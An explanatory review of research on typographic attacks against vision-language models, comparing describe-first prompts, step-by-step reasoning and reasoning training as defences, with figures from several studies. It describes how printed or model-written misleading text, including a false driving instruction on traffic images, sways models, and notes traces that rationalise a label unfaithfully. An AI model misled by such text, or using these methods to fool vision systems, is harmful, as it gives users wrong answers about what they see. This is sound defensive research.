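# Chain-of-thought and reasoning-trained models when text in an image contradicts the picture

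## What is a text–image conflict, and how can a model be made to reason about one?

A vision-language model, such as a chat assistant that accepts photographs, takes images and text as input and answers in text. Photographs often contain writing, and people often send them with a caption or remark, so the model frequently has two sources for the same fact. A text–image conflict occurs when text in or alongside the image contradicts what the picture shows.

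For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. One picture shows a clock beside a note with the handwritten word "taxi". Given the question "What entity is depicted in the image?", the model must choose between "clock" and "taxi". The right answer is "clock", because the question is about the object. The model may mention the note, but the note isn't evidence of what the object is. If the question were which word is on the note, "taxi" would be right.

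Some questions don't make clear whether text laid over the picture counts as a source. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos with short overlaid claims in *VisualTrust*, and they give the example "what is the price?". A price in the overlay may be a fair source for that question, but not for one about "the price on the shelf tag". They kept only questions whose wording rules out the overlay as a source. Without such screening, a test counts some reasonable answers as errors and makes the models look worse than they are.

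### Origin

The problem was first noticed in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in early 2021. CLIP scores how well an image and a piece of text match, and people use it as a classifier by giving it a list of labels and taking the best match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This makes the model easy to fool with only pen and paper. The Decoder reproduced a picture of an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it, which CLIP classified as an iPod. OpenAI used the name "typographic attack" in *Multimodal neurons*, its summary of the work for general readers.

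Goh and colleagues also automated the attack. CLIP's top guess for one photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" printed over the photograph eight times, the top guess was "pizza", at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. They compared this with the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. People slow down to cope with the harder task, but CLIP cannot, and its error rate on such words was very high. Reasoning might help because a model that writes before it answers can spend more computation on a hard case.

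Chat models also have this weakness. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, misled GPT-4V, Google Bard, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with words printed on images. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, measured how much added text lowered the accuracy of four models on five sets of images (pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food). Average accuracy was 52.9% with no added text, 36.4% with the name of a random wrong class, and 19.7% when GPT-4V wrote the text, which gave a wrong class and a plausible description. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the text in the image. GPT-4V improved the most and LLaVA a little, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 got worse. None of the four regained the accuracy it had without the attack.

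### How a reasoning trace becomes input to the answer

Most models of this kind combine a vision encoder with a language model. The vision encoder, which in LLaVA is the image half of CLIP, divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of units called tokens, some from the picture and some from the prompt. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has already written.

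A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. Given a picture *v* and a question *q*, a model that answers at once draws its answer *a* from the probabilities P(*a* | *v*, *q*). A model that reasons first draws a trace *r* from P(*r* | *v*, *q*) and then an answer from P(*a* | *v*, *q*, *r*). The picture is still available at the second step, but the trace is now evidence too.

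Text in the trace can help or hurt the answer. If the trace for the clock mentions a round dial and two hands, the model has a second source in favor of "clock", but if it contains "the label identifies the object as a taxi", the model has a second copy of the label. Cheng and colleagues relied on the helpful effect, using a prompt that demands more description so that the model would produce text about the picture and could use it in answering. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the harmful effect in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They began the models' traces with a false statement about the picture and let the models continue, and accuracy fell substantially. The false text was in the trace itself, not in the image or the user's prompt.

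### Ways of eliciting reasoning

The simplest method is to change the prompt. In describe-first prompting, the user asks the model to describe the image before answering the question. The description may or may not include the label, but the model writes it before having to choose an option. Alternatively, the user can ask for reasons, for instance by telling the model to think step by step. This reasoning is directed at an answer from the first sentence, so it can more easily become a justification for whichever option was already most likely.

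Developers can also train a model to reason before it answers. One method is to fine-tune it on examples that each contain a question, a worked chain of reasoning and an answer, so that it learns to imitate them. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the kinds of output that were rewarded more likely. In this report, a "reasoning-trained model" is one trained with reinforcement learning in this way. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a trace that reaches "clock" by a bad argument gets the same reward as one that uses the dial as evidence.

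Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the two kinds of training produced different behavior. Models fine-tuned on written reasoning behaved much like ordinary chat models, both in how much misleading cues swayed them and in how rarely their traces mentioned the cues. Models trained by reinforcement learning differed on both measures.

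Many recent models also have a switch between a direct mode, which answers at once, and a reasoning mode, which writes a trace first. Comparing these modes helps isolate the effect of reasoning because both use the same trained weights. A comparison between a reasoning-trained model and the model it started from is harder to interpret because training changed the weights. The trained model may be misled less by a label because it has become better at recognizing objects, regardless of what it writes in the trace. Zhao and colleagues partly separate the effect of the changed weights from that of reasoning by inserting a short trace with no substantive reasoning into a trained model, which discourages it from reasoning before it answers.

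### Text in the image and text in the prompt

In a typographic conflict, the misleading text is inside the image, as a label, sign or overlay, while in a prompt-text conflict it is in the prompt, as a caption or hint. The text contradicts the picture in both cases, but there are good reasons to treat them separately.

The text reaches the language model by different routes. Words in a prompt become tokens directly. Words in a picture must first pass through the vision encoder, and Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced part of that route in CLIP. They found a small set of attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another, which carry written text into the vector CLIP uses to summarize the whole image. The set made up at most 10.1% of the heads in any model they tested. Switching it off improved accuracy on images with misleading words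 by up to 22.06%, at a cost of less than 1% on ordinary images. A caption in the prompt does not pass through these heads, so this repair could do nothing about it. (Chat models often take the patch vectors from the encoder and not the summary vector, so the same heads may matter less there.)

The same words can affect a model differently when they appear in an image instead of as plain text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training, either as plain text or as an image of that text. They subtracted the rate at which a model followed the text version from the rate at which it followed the image version, then divided by the sum of the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +42.86% on one of the two datasets, the score a model would get if it followed the passage 50% of the time as an image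 and 20% of the time as text. The two LLaVA models followed the plain text more often on both datasets. When the models received two contradictory passages together, one in each form, reversing the order changed which form was favored overall in 8 of the 13 models on the dataset where Claude scored +42.86%. These passages conflicted with the models' memory and not with a photograph, so the figures do not apply to the clock and the taxi, but they are a reason not to assume that a result for one location holds for the other.

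The two also seem to come from different sources. A caption or hint in the prompt comes from the user, so a model trained to be helpful has some reason to give it weight. That reason doesn't apply to a sticky note in a photograph. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction for their videos, where a model that accepts the on-screen claim is not giving in to user pressure, because nobody in the conversation asks it to endorse the claim.

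### Three measures

Suppose a test has N images. A model gets C of them right when they are clean. Of those C images, it changes its answer to the label's word on F once the misleading text is there. With the misleading text it gets W of the N images right in total. If the added text points to the correct answer instead, it gets R right. Then:

- Attack success rate = F / C
- Accuracy drop = (C − W) / N
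- Cue gap = (R − W) / N

The attack success rate excludes images that the model could not classify without the attack. The accuracy drop compares totals, so it also counts errors unrelated to the word on the label. The cue gap, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call the accuracy gap, requires no clean images. They made pairs of questions that differ only in whether the cue favors the right answer or a wrong one, and subtracted one accuracy from the other.

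All three measures can be calculated from the data of Zhu and colleagues. Across eleven models, all with reasoning switched on, mean accuracy was 90.1% with no claim on the screen, 98.5% with an accurate claim and 51.9% with a misleading one. The accuracy drop is 38.2 points. The cue gap is 46.6 points, because it adds the 8.4 points by which an accurate claim helped. The attack success rate was 42.8%. Only 0.6% of the answers that had been correct changed to some other error, so the misleading claim was steering the models toward its own answer and not just confusing them.

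The measures can also rank two modes differently. In a hypothetical test of 200 images, every answer that goes from right to wrong when the label is added changes to the label's word, and no wrong answer becomes right.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Lost to the label | 40 | 36 |
| Right with the label | 120 (60%) | 84 (42%) |
| Attack success rate | 40/160 = 25% | 36/120 = 30% |
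| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 18 points |

Mode A has a lower attack success rate than mode B but a larger accuracy drop. Under the example's assumptions, the drop equals the success rate multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives 20 points for mode A (25% of 80%) and 18 points for mode B (30% of 60%). Mode B's drop is smaller only because its clean accuracy is lower. Tests by Qraitem and colleagues show a similar pattern. Adding the name of a random class to the image lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for MiniGPT-4 and 6.7 points for GPT-4V, but MiniGPT-4 had been right on only 27.7% of the images beforehand, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4V.

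The attack success rate also has a weakness, because its denominator differs between modes. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether images with misleading text printed on them were real photographs or AI-generated. They computed each success rate over the images that the same model, in the same mode, had classified correctly without the text. On one dataset, Qwen3.8-24B recognized 93.04% of the real photographs in direct mode and 77.36% in reasoning mode, so its two success rates describe different sets of images. If the photographs missing from the smaller set are the difficult ones, the comparison is slightly unfair to direct mode. Counting only images that both modes classify correctly without the text would remove the problem.

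The mere presence of text also causes some errors. In the same experiment, two random words on a real photograph changed 6.67% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts to "fake", while a false authenticity label changed 32.92%. Without the random words as a control, one would attribute the whole 32.92% to the label's meaning. The way success rates are calculated has also changed over the years. Goh and colleagues excluded only test images already in the target class and kept those CLIP had got wrong, so their success rates (97% for the best attack) are not comparable with newer ones.

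### What "better" can mean

In the simplest sense, a reasoning mode does better than a direct mode on the clock and the taxi if it gives fewer wrong answers. The three measures cover only this. A second possible goal is for the model to notice the conflict, which here means that its trace or answer mentions the disagreement between text and picture. A person relying on the model could then check the photograph. A third is disclosure, an honest account of the decision in which the trace states that the cue influenced the answer.

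Noticing a conflict, answering correctly and explaining the answer honestly don't always occur together. In the prompt-text tests by Zhao and colleagues, correct answers often came from traces that disregarded the misleading caption entirely, so the models were right without noticing the conflict. Zhu and colleagues found traces in which models mentioned an inconsistency between the claim and the video, then explained it away and answered wrongly. Balasubramanian and colleagues quote a trace in which the model calls the suggested answer spatially impossible but adopts it anyway, saying it must follow the hint, so its explanation is honest even though its answer is wrong.

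Researchers often check answer–trace consistency, which is whether the final answer matches the conclusion reached in the trace. This is easier to check than honesty. Zhao and colleagues call it "faithfulness", but note that it does not reveal what inside the model produced the answer. A low score is a warning sign, but a high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trace may be a rationalization, meaning that it justifies the written label instead of testing it against the picture. A trace that argues at length for the written label "taxi" and ends in the answer "taxi" is fully consistent, even if it never tests that label against the picture.

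## Does describing the image before answering reduce the pull of a written label?

Describing the image before answering greatly reduces the pull of a written label in the older models where researchers have tested it, but it is less clear that the description itself causes the improvement. The main evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who built a collection of images called TypoD and compared six prompts on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. The model is now outdated, but the experiment is still worth examining in detail because the prompts ask for progressively more description.

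### Six prompts on LLaVA-1.5

Every conflict in TypoD is typographic. In the base set, TypoD-Base, a program prints a white, fully opaque word or number on the picture, 15 pixels high and slightly up and to the left of the center. There are four tasks:

- Object recognition: a photograph carries the name of a different, randomly chosen category.
- Visual attributes: the model must give the color of an object in an indoor scene that carries the name of another color.
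- Counting: a picture of two to ten objects carries a wrong number.
- Commonsense reasoning: the question requires some knowledge of the world, and the picture carries one of the wrong answer options.

*Typographic Attacks in Large Multimodal Models Can be Alleviated* (Cheng, Xiao and Xu, 2024), an early version of the same work, gives the sizes as 500 images for objects, 200 for colors, 400 for counting and 500 for reasoning.

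The baseline prompt asks the question and tells the model to answer immediately with an option letter. The second does the same but first tells the model to focus on colors, shapes, composition and other visual aspects. The third asks for a description, the fourth for a detailed description, and the fifth for a detailed description with the focus instruction added. The sixth and last asks for a detailed description, then a second pass to add anything the first missed. Cheng and colleagues repeated the series on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6.

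| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, with label | Drop, LLaVA-1.5 | Drop, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter at once | 87.3% | 45.2% | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Focus, then letter at once | 88.6% | 57.0% | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Describe | 93.4% | 69.3% | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| Describe in detail | 93.5% | 72.2% | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Focus and describe in detail | 92.8% | 73.1% | 19.7 | 12.7 |
| Describe in two steps | 92.3% | 74.0% | 18.2 | 11.3 |

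The description prompts rank in the same order for both models. The first description provides most of the benefit, and each further request for detail adds one to four points.

The size of the effect varies by task. With the letter-only prompt, LLaVA-1.5 lost 62.2 points on objects, 42.6 on reasoning, 34.4 on counting and 30.0 on colors. After the two-step description, it lost 20.2 on counting and 9.2 on colors. The overall drop is a plain average of the four tasks, so the drops on objects and reasoning must have averaged 21.7 points, down from 52.4 with the letter-only prompt.

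| Task | Letter at once | Focus, then letter | Describe | Describe in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 54.0 | 48.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 |
| Colors | 7.2 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Counting | 26.3 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning | 43.9 | 45.4 | 29.4 | 15.5 |

The clearest gain is in object recognition, the task most similar to the clock with the "taxi" note. LLaVA-1.6 named 44.0% of the labeled objects correctly when it answered immediately and 84.3% after the two-step description. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed (98.0% and 97.0%).

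The smaller drops in the reasoning row somewhat overstate how much the descriptions help. Accuracy on labeled images rose by about 22 points, but the drop also shrank because accuracy on clean images fell from 89.7% to 83.2%. Switching from the focused description to the two-step one left accuracy on labeled images at 67.6% and lowered only clean accuracy, so it caused more mistakes on clean images without increasing resistance to the label.

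### Is it the description that helps?

The focus instruction alone cut LLaVA-1.5's drop from 42.3 to 31.6 points, although the model wrote no description. That is 10.7 of the 24.1 points gained with the best prompt, or 44%. The contributions of the focus instruction and the description are not additive, so the other 56% cannot be attributed to descriptions. A plain request to describe the image, with no focus instruction, cut the drop by about 18 points, while adding the focus instruction to a detailed description cut it by only 1.5 more. The two kinds of prompt seem to have partly the same effect.

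On LLaVA-1.6, the focus instruction added only 0.4 points of the total 21.5-point gain, and it made the drops on colors and reasoning slightly larger. Nearly all of the improvement came with the prompts that have the model write something before it chooses. The large effect of the focus wording on LLaVA-1.5 may well be specific to that model.

Even so, the description prompts also delay the answer. With the letter-only prompt, the model's first word is its answer. With a description prompt, the model first writes a sentence or more, and then, in the dialogues that Cheng and colleagues print, the user repeats the question and demands the letter. Writing any text before the choice might help by giving the model more computation, and a request for reasons would provide the same delay. To separate the effect of the description from that of the delay, one could have the model first write something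 irrelevant of equal length, such as a restatement of the question. Cheng and colleagues did not include that control.

The model sees the question and the answer options before it starts writing, so its "description" can simply be an answer to the question. In one printed dialogue, the question is how many beds are in the image, the choices are two and nine, and the model's entire description is "There are two beds in the image." When the model is later asked for a letter, it only has to match its own answer to an option. Part of the gain on such questions may come from letting the model answer in words before it has to pick from a list containing the misleading option.

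LLaVA-1.5 also improved on counting questions without any misleading number, from 74.4% correct when it answered immediately to 90.7% after a plain description. Describing the image evidently made the model better at counting in general, which helps users but isn't specific to written labels.

Model choice can matter as much as the prompt. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 lost 16.3 points when it answered immediately, about the same as the 13-billion-parameter version lost after describing the image in detail.

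### The attention account

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that the printed word draws the model's attention away from the rest of the image, and that a prompt rich in visual language draws it back. They first tested CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, on 500 photographs, each with a random wrong category printed on it. CLIP initially had two captions to choose from, "an image of" the object and "an image of" the thing named by the label. They then added captions that mention the writing, such as a stingray with the words "tape player" on it. Adding these captions improved classification by 30% for the smaller version of CLIP and 58% for the larger one.

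This is good evidence that the encoder's output still contains information about the object. The added captions also included a tape player with "tape player" written on it, so CLIP had to tell a labeled stingray from a labeled tape player, rather than just choose a caption that mentions the words. It usually could. The failure with the short list then comes from how the captions use the information about the object, which a better prompt could recover.

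The evidence for LLaVA itself is weaker, consisting of heat maps for a few images. One kind highlights the regions of the picture on which the model's output depends most. In the examples, it highlights the printed word after the simple prompt and the object after the descriptive prompt. The other kind shows how strongly each word attends to earlier words in one layer of the language model, and here the final answer attends to words in the description.

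These maps show that the wrong and right answers draw on different parts of the input, but not that the shift in attention caused the better answer. If the model answers "barn", a map of what supports that answer will highlight the barn, whatever led the model to it. A handful of examples also can't show how often the pattern holds. A stronger test would intervene, for instance by blocking the final answer from attending to the description and checking whether the model goes back to following the label.

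LLaVA's vision encoder processes the image without seeing the prompt, so its output is the same whatever the user writes. The prompt can change only how the language model uses that output. This is another problem for Cheng and colleagues' explanation as worded, which is that informative prompts reduce the vision encoder's attention to the text in the image. Other designs do pass the prompt to the encoder, including the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026). On ImageNet photographs with text stickers, the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" raised that model's accuracy significantly. That result is weak evidence about chat models like LLaVA, in which the instruction arrives after the encoder has finished.

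### Telling the model to ignore the text

The abstract of the paper by Cheng and colleagues reports a larger improvement than the table above, from 42.07 to 13.90 points. The 13.90 figure comes from a two-step description prompt that also included the words "unaffected by typographic texts", which Cheng and colleagues added to three of their LLaVA-1.5 prompts in the appendix. Without those words, the same prompt gave 18.2.

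The effect of the added words depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. With the focus prompt, where the model still answers at once, they reduced the drop only from 31.6 to 30.1 points. With the plain description, they reduced it from 24.1 to 15.7, a smaller drop than with the two-step description alone. One plausible reason is that a model writing a description can follow the instruction as it writes, by leaving the label out or marking it as mere writing, while a model that must immediately answer with a letter can't.

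Although the focus prompt produced a small average gain, it also made models worse at counting questions. When Cheng and colleagues added the instruction, counting accuracy with a misleading number fell from 54.4% to 34.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.8%. The average still rose because the other tasks improved. Qraitem and colleagues had seen similarly uneven results across models.

A newer experiment, reported in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), shows how fragile such instructions are. It adapted the Stroop test for vision-language models by combining ten color words with ten inks, which gives 90 conflicting images, such as RED in blue ink, and 10 matching ones. As with a sticky note beside a clock, the text is inside the image, but here the model can't disregard that part of the picture because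 the question is about the word's own appearance.

Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, got every image right when the written word matched its ink color. When the two conflicted, its accuracy was 31.1% with a long instruction that included "Ignore the written word" and 60.0% with the shorter question "What is the ink color of the text in the image?", followed by a request for one color word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the written word may have primed the model to attend to it.

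Their appendix weakens that explanation, because no simple rule about whether the prompt mentions the written word fits the results. They tried nine wordings, including a repeat of the short question (which scored 58% this time), and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A prompt to name the ink and "not the written word" scored 45%. The worst prompt, at 24%, asked for the ink color only and did not mention the word. The best, at 97%, was "What is the color of the letters in this picture?", while a request to state the ink color of the letters scored 37%.

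The spread also affects how to read the description results. All of these prompts asked for a single color, so the model wrote no description or reasoning, yet accuracy still varied by 73 points. One of the better prompts, at 83%, told the model not to describe anything else. If wording alone can change accuracy this much, comparing one direct prompt with one describe-first prompt cannot establish how much describing helps. That requires several wordings of each. Cheng and colleagues tested five alternatives to the baseline. On both LLaVA models, the four that ask for a description beat both the baseline and the fifth alternative, which does not ask for one. This makes an accident of wording less likely, but they tried only one wording of the baseline.

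### When the description copies the label

A description is only useful if it gets the object right. The model writes it from the same encoder output that led to the wrong direct answer, so the label can also appear in the description. It matters whether the description presents the label as writing or as the object. LLaVA-1.5 described one test image as "a barn with the words 'Mountain Bike' written on it", and then chose the barn.

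Cheng and colleagues print several descriptions, all of which present the label as writing on the object, such as a rooster with "sunscreen" on it or a sea creature with "tape" on it. They do not count how often LLaVA described the label this way. So when the model still answers wrongly after a two-step description, the description may have named the wrong object, or it may have been correct and the model may have chosen the label's option anyway. Fixing the first problem would require better perception, and fixing the second would require better use of the trace.

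Teker and colleagues come close to measuring this. They asked six generative models "What color is the word in this image?", let them answer freely, and sorted the answers by whether they named the ink, the written color, both or neither. On the conflicting images:

- Kosmos-2 never reported the ink. It consistently described the written word.
- InstructBLIP reported the ink 28.9% of the time.
- BLIP-2 named both in 31.1% of its answers, for example by saying that the word BLUE is written in red.
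- LLaVA-1.6 reported the ink in 54.4%, and was the only model of the six to name the ink more often than the word.

BLIP-2's double answers resemble the barn description because they keep the two sources separate. Kosmos-2's answers show the danger, since a description that contains only the label includes nothing that could correct it. But the question is ambiguous. As Teker and colleagues acknowledge, someone asked what color the word is might reasonably read out the word. Some of these answers are therefore misunderstandings, and models would probably copy the label less often if the question were clear. The models also didn't have to use their answers in a second step.

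The encoder may partly explain the copying. Teker and colleagues extracted one vector from CLIP for each written color word and one for each ink color. The word vectors were about twice as long on average (6.36 against 2.99) and easier to tell apart. Editing an image's representation to replace one word with another worked for every pair, but replacing one ink color with another worked for only 36.7% of pairs. If a chat model receives something similar from its encoder, the written word is easier to put into a description. They made these edits only in CLIP, and color may be a harder case than a whole object such as a barn.

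### Inspecting the text first, on newer models

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested three open models and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 8,558 images with misleading text. GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% correctly on Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs with sticky notes, without any defense, so a describe-first prompt could barely improve its accuracy there. But it answered only 54.8% correctly on images where a model had written the misleading text to suit the picture.

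Lu and colleagues compared their own method with artifact-aware prompting, which Qraitem and colleagues proposed in 2025. This method prompts the model to inspect the image for suspicious text or logos, then answer with that inspection in context. Like describe-first prompting, it makes the model write before choosing, but about the label rather than the object. The table gives accuracy when misleading text is present.

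| Model | Sticky notes: no defense / inspect first | Model-written text: no defense / inspect first | All images: no defense / inspect first / QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 / 96.6 | 17.1 / 19.0 | 46.8 / 52.0 / 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 / 86.9 | 11.3 / 14.4 | 43.8 / 46.2 / 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 / 89.4 | 4.5 / 10.7 | 33.2 / 45.2 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 / 99.7 | 54.8 / 50.8 | 72.7 / 71.9 / 85.8 |

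Inspecting the text first helped three of the four models against sticky notes, but it did little against the model-written text and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Across all the images, it corrected 18.8% to 29.2% of the answers that the text had turned from right to wrong. It also turned some answers wrong that had stayed right under the attack, including 13.0% of such answers for LLaVA-OneVision. Inspection may miss text written to fit the picture because such text doesn't look suspicious.

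QuISE edits the image rather than relying on the model to ignore the text in it. The model lists the text it sees and picks out any that could affect the answer. A text-recognition program then locates that text, and an editing program replaces it with words unrelated to the question or the image. The system makes two edited copies with different replacement words and asks the model the same question about each. If the two answers agree, the system accepts them. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer. This corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that the misleading text had made wrong, and spoiled about 1% or less of those that had stayed right. The idea came from a smaller trial on 600 images, in which two of the models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Changing only the look of the misleading text, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing or removing the words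 themselves raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% the models reached on the clean images.

Editing the image lowers scores when the question is about the writing in it, such as a shop sign or a price tag. On 1,000 ordinary questions that require reading text in a photograph, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score with QuISE and about 40% with a single edited copy and no check for agreement. A describe-first prompt leaves the writing in place, so it should do less damage on such questions, but Lu and colleagues did not test one, either on these questions or against the attacks.

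## Does giving reasons before the answer help?

Asking for reasons before the answer protected some older models against altered images, but those images contained no misleading text. There is very little direct evidence about written labels, and one defense that researchers cite as "detailed reasoning" actually asks for a description. In a 2026 experiment, three of four models were easier to mislead when they gave reasons before the answer than when they gave them afterwards.

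Unlike a description, these reasons, or rationale, can draw on anything the model knows and not just on what is in the image.

### Altered pixels, with no text to read

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, changed the pixels of each picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, in order to push the model toward a wrong answer letter. The test did not involve a conflict between text and image, and the models are now old, but it is a clear early case of a rationale making a difference.

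The models answered multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a photograph, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science courses. They either answered directly or followed a prompt that asked for at least three sentences of rationale and then an answer. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy under attack was 0.74% when it answered directly and 36.22% when it gave a rationale first. For the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT4, accuracy was 0.76% with direct answers and 16.06% with rationales. LLaVA needed fine-tuning before it could write rationales, so its result doesn't show the effect of prompting alone. MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo, the third model, needed only the prompt.

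Wang and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with a rationale, which favors the rationale condition. Before the attack, accuracy on these questions was 100% with a rationale, while direct answers were 92.21% accurate for LLaVA and 61.38% for the smaller MiniGPT4. Dividing each condition's accuracy under attack by its accuracy before the attack makes the comparison fairer.

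| Model and questions | Direct accuracy, before / under attack | Share kept, direct | Share kept, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 92.2 / 0.7 | 0.8% | 36.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 83.2 / 1.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61.4 / 0.8 | 1.2% | 16.1% |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 66.3 / 1.2 | 1.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, A-OKVQA | 42.7 / 1.5 | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 63.6 / 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% |
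| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 34.8 / 3.5 | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 34.6 / 3.7 | 10.6% | 34.7% |

The shares for direct answers are upper limits, based on the assumption that every answer that was right under attack was also right before it. Answering with a rationale still does better by 12 to 56 points in seven of the eight rows. For OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA it has almost no advantage, although the raw accuracies (3.52% and 11.14%) differ about threefold. Dividing doesn't completely remove the selection effect, because these are still images on which a rationale happened to work.

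Even when it gave reasons first, LLaVA lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers on A-OKVQA, and Wang and colleagues call the added robustness marginal. When they made the models skip their reasoning, that benefit shrank for every model.

The rationale usually changed along with the answer, although the attack targeted only the answer letter. The rationale changed in 100% of successful attacks on MiniGPT4, 97.89% on LLaVA and 84.25% on OpenFlamingo. In one example, a model described an image of a panda as a black and white photograph of a bison, then answered "bison".

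These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for failed attacks, because altering the pixels may change some of the wording even when the attack fails. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 images per model, including failures, for a version of the attack aimed at both the rationale and the answer. Successful attacks had often changed the words that the answer depended on, and the answer tended to stay right when the rationale changed little or not at all.

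### Why a label may get past the rationale

If the model answers directly, the altered pixels only have to change the answer letter, which the model writes first. A model that gives a rationale writes several sentences based on the picture before it reaches that letter. If those sentences still describe a panda, they are evidence for "panda", so the attack has to either change the description or overcome its influence on the answer.

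The rationale hindered the pixel attack, but it doesn't hinder a written label in the same way, because the model can read the label and repeat it in the rationale. The label is then part of the text the model draws on for its answer.

A false label can also include a reason to believe it. In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write false answers to questions about traffic scenes, to be printed on the images. For a question about what the car was doing and why, the false answer was "Accelerate rapidly, there is no jaywalker on the road." A model that has to give reasons could copy this reason from the image.

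However, models can also reject a label more easily because they can read it. A model can write that a note contradicts the object beside it, which it couldn't do for a pixel change it has no words for. The pixel experiments can't show whether models more often repeat a label or challenge it.

### Answer first or reasons first?

Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, directly tested whether giving reasons before the answer helps. They collected 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and paired each with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. One picture shows a khanjar, a traditional dagger, and the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately as true or false.

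These conflicts come from the model's background knowledge. The false statement appears in the prompt only as the claim to judge, and it is plausible because it fits that knowledge of the region. No caption or label presents it as true, so the results are only indirect evidence about the clock and the taxi.

Mousi and colleagues used three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict followed by evidence, or reasoning followed by a verdict. Their main measure is the share of images on which the model misjudged at least one false statement, among those on which it judged the true statement correctly. Each cell in the table gives this error rate for the three prompts in that order. The dialect column averages Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. Fanar-Oryx and AIN are models with extra training in Arabic.

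| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10 / 8 / 12% | 14 / 11 / 15% | 17 / 14 / 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19 / 18 / 16% | 30 / 27 / 23% | 32 / 31 / 24% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12 / 12 / 13% | 14 / 11 / 34% | 15 / 11 / 39% |
| AIN | 14 / 11 / 25% | 55 / 35 / 66% | 79 / 43 / 63% |

Qwen, Fanar-Oryx and AIN had higher error rates in every column when they reasoned before answering than when they gave evidence afterwards. Gemma's rate fell in every column, although Mousi and colleagues call the increase consistent in their abstract. They report significance tests for this comparison in English and Modern Standard Arabic, and the changes for all four models are statistically significant in both.

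It is less clear that reasoning first hurts when the comparison is with giving only a verdict. Reasoning first made little difference to Qwen, and it lowered AIN's error rate in the dialects from 79% to 63%. It seems harmful in large part because the answer-first prompt did well.

The evidence the model writes can't explain that prompt's success, because the model gives its verdict first. Only the request for evidence could have affected the verdict. In the dialects, adding that request cut AIN's error rate by 36 points, while the rate rose by 20 points when the reasoning came first. Mousi and colleagues tried one template for each order, so some of the difference between the orders may also be due to wording, as it was in the color-naming tests by Teker and colleagues.

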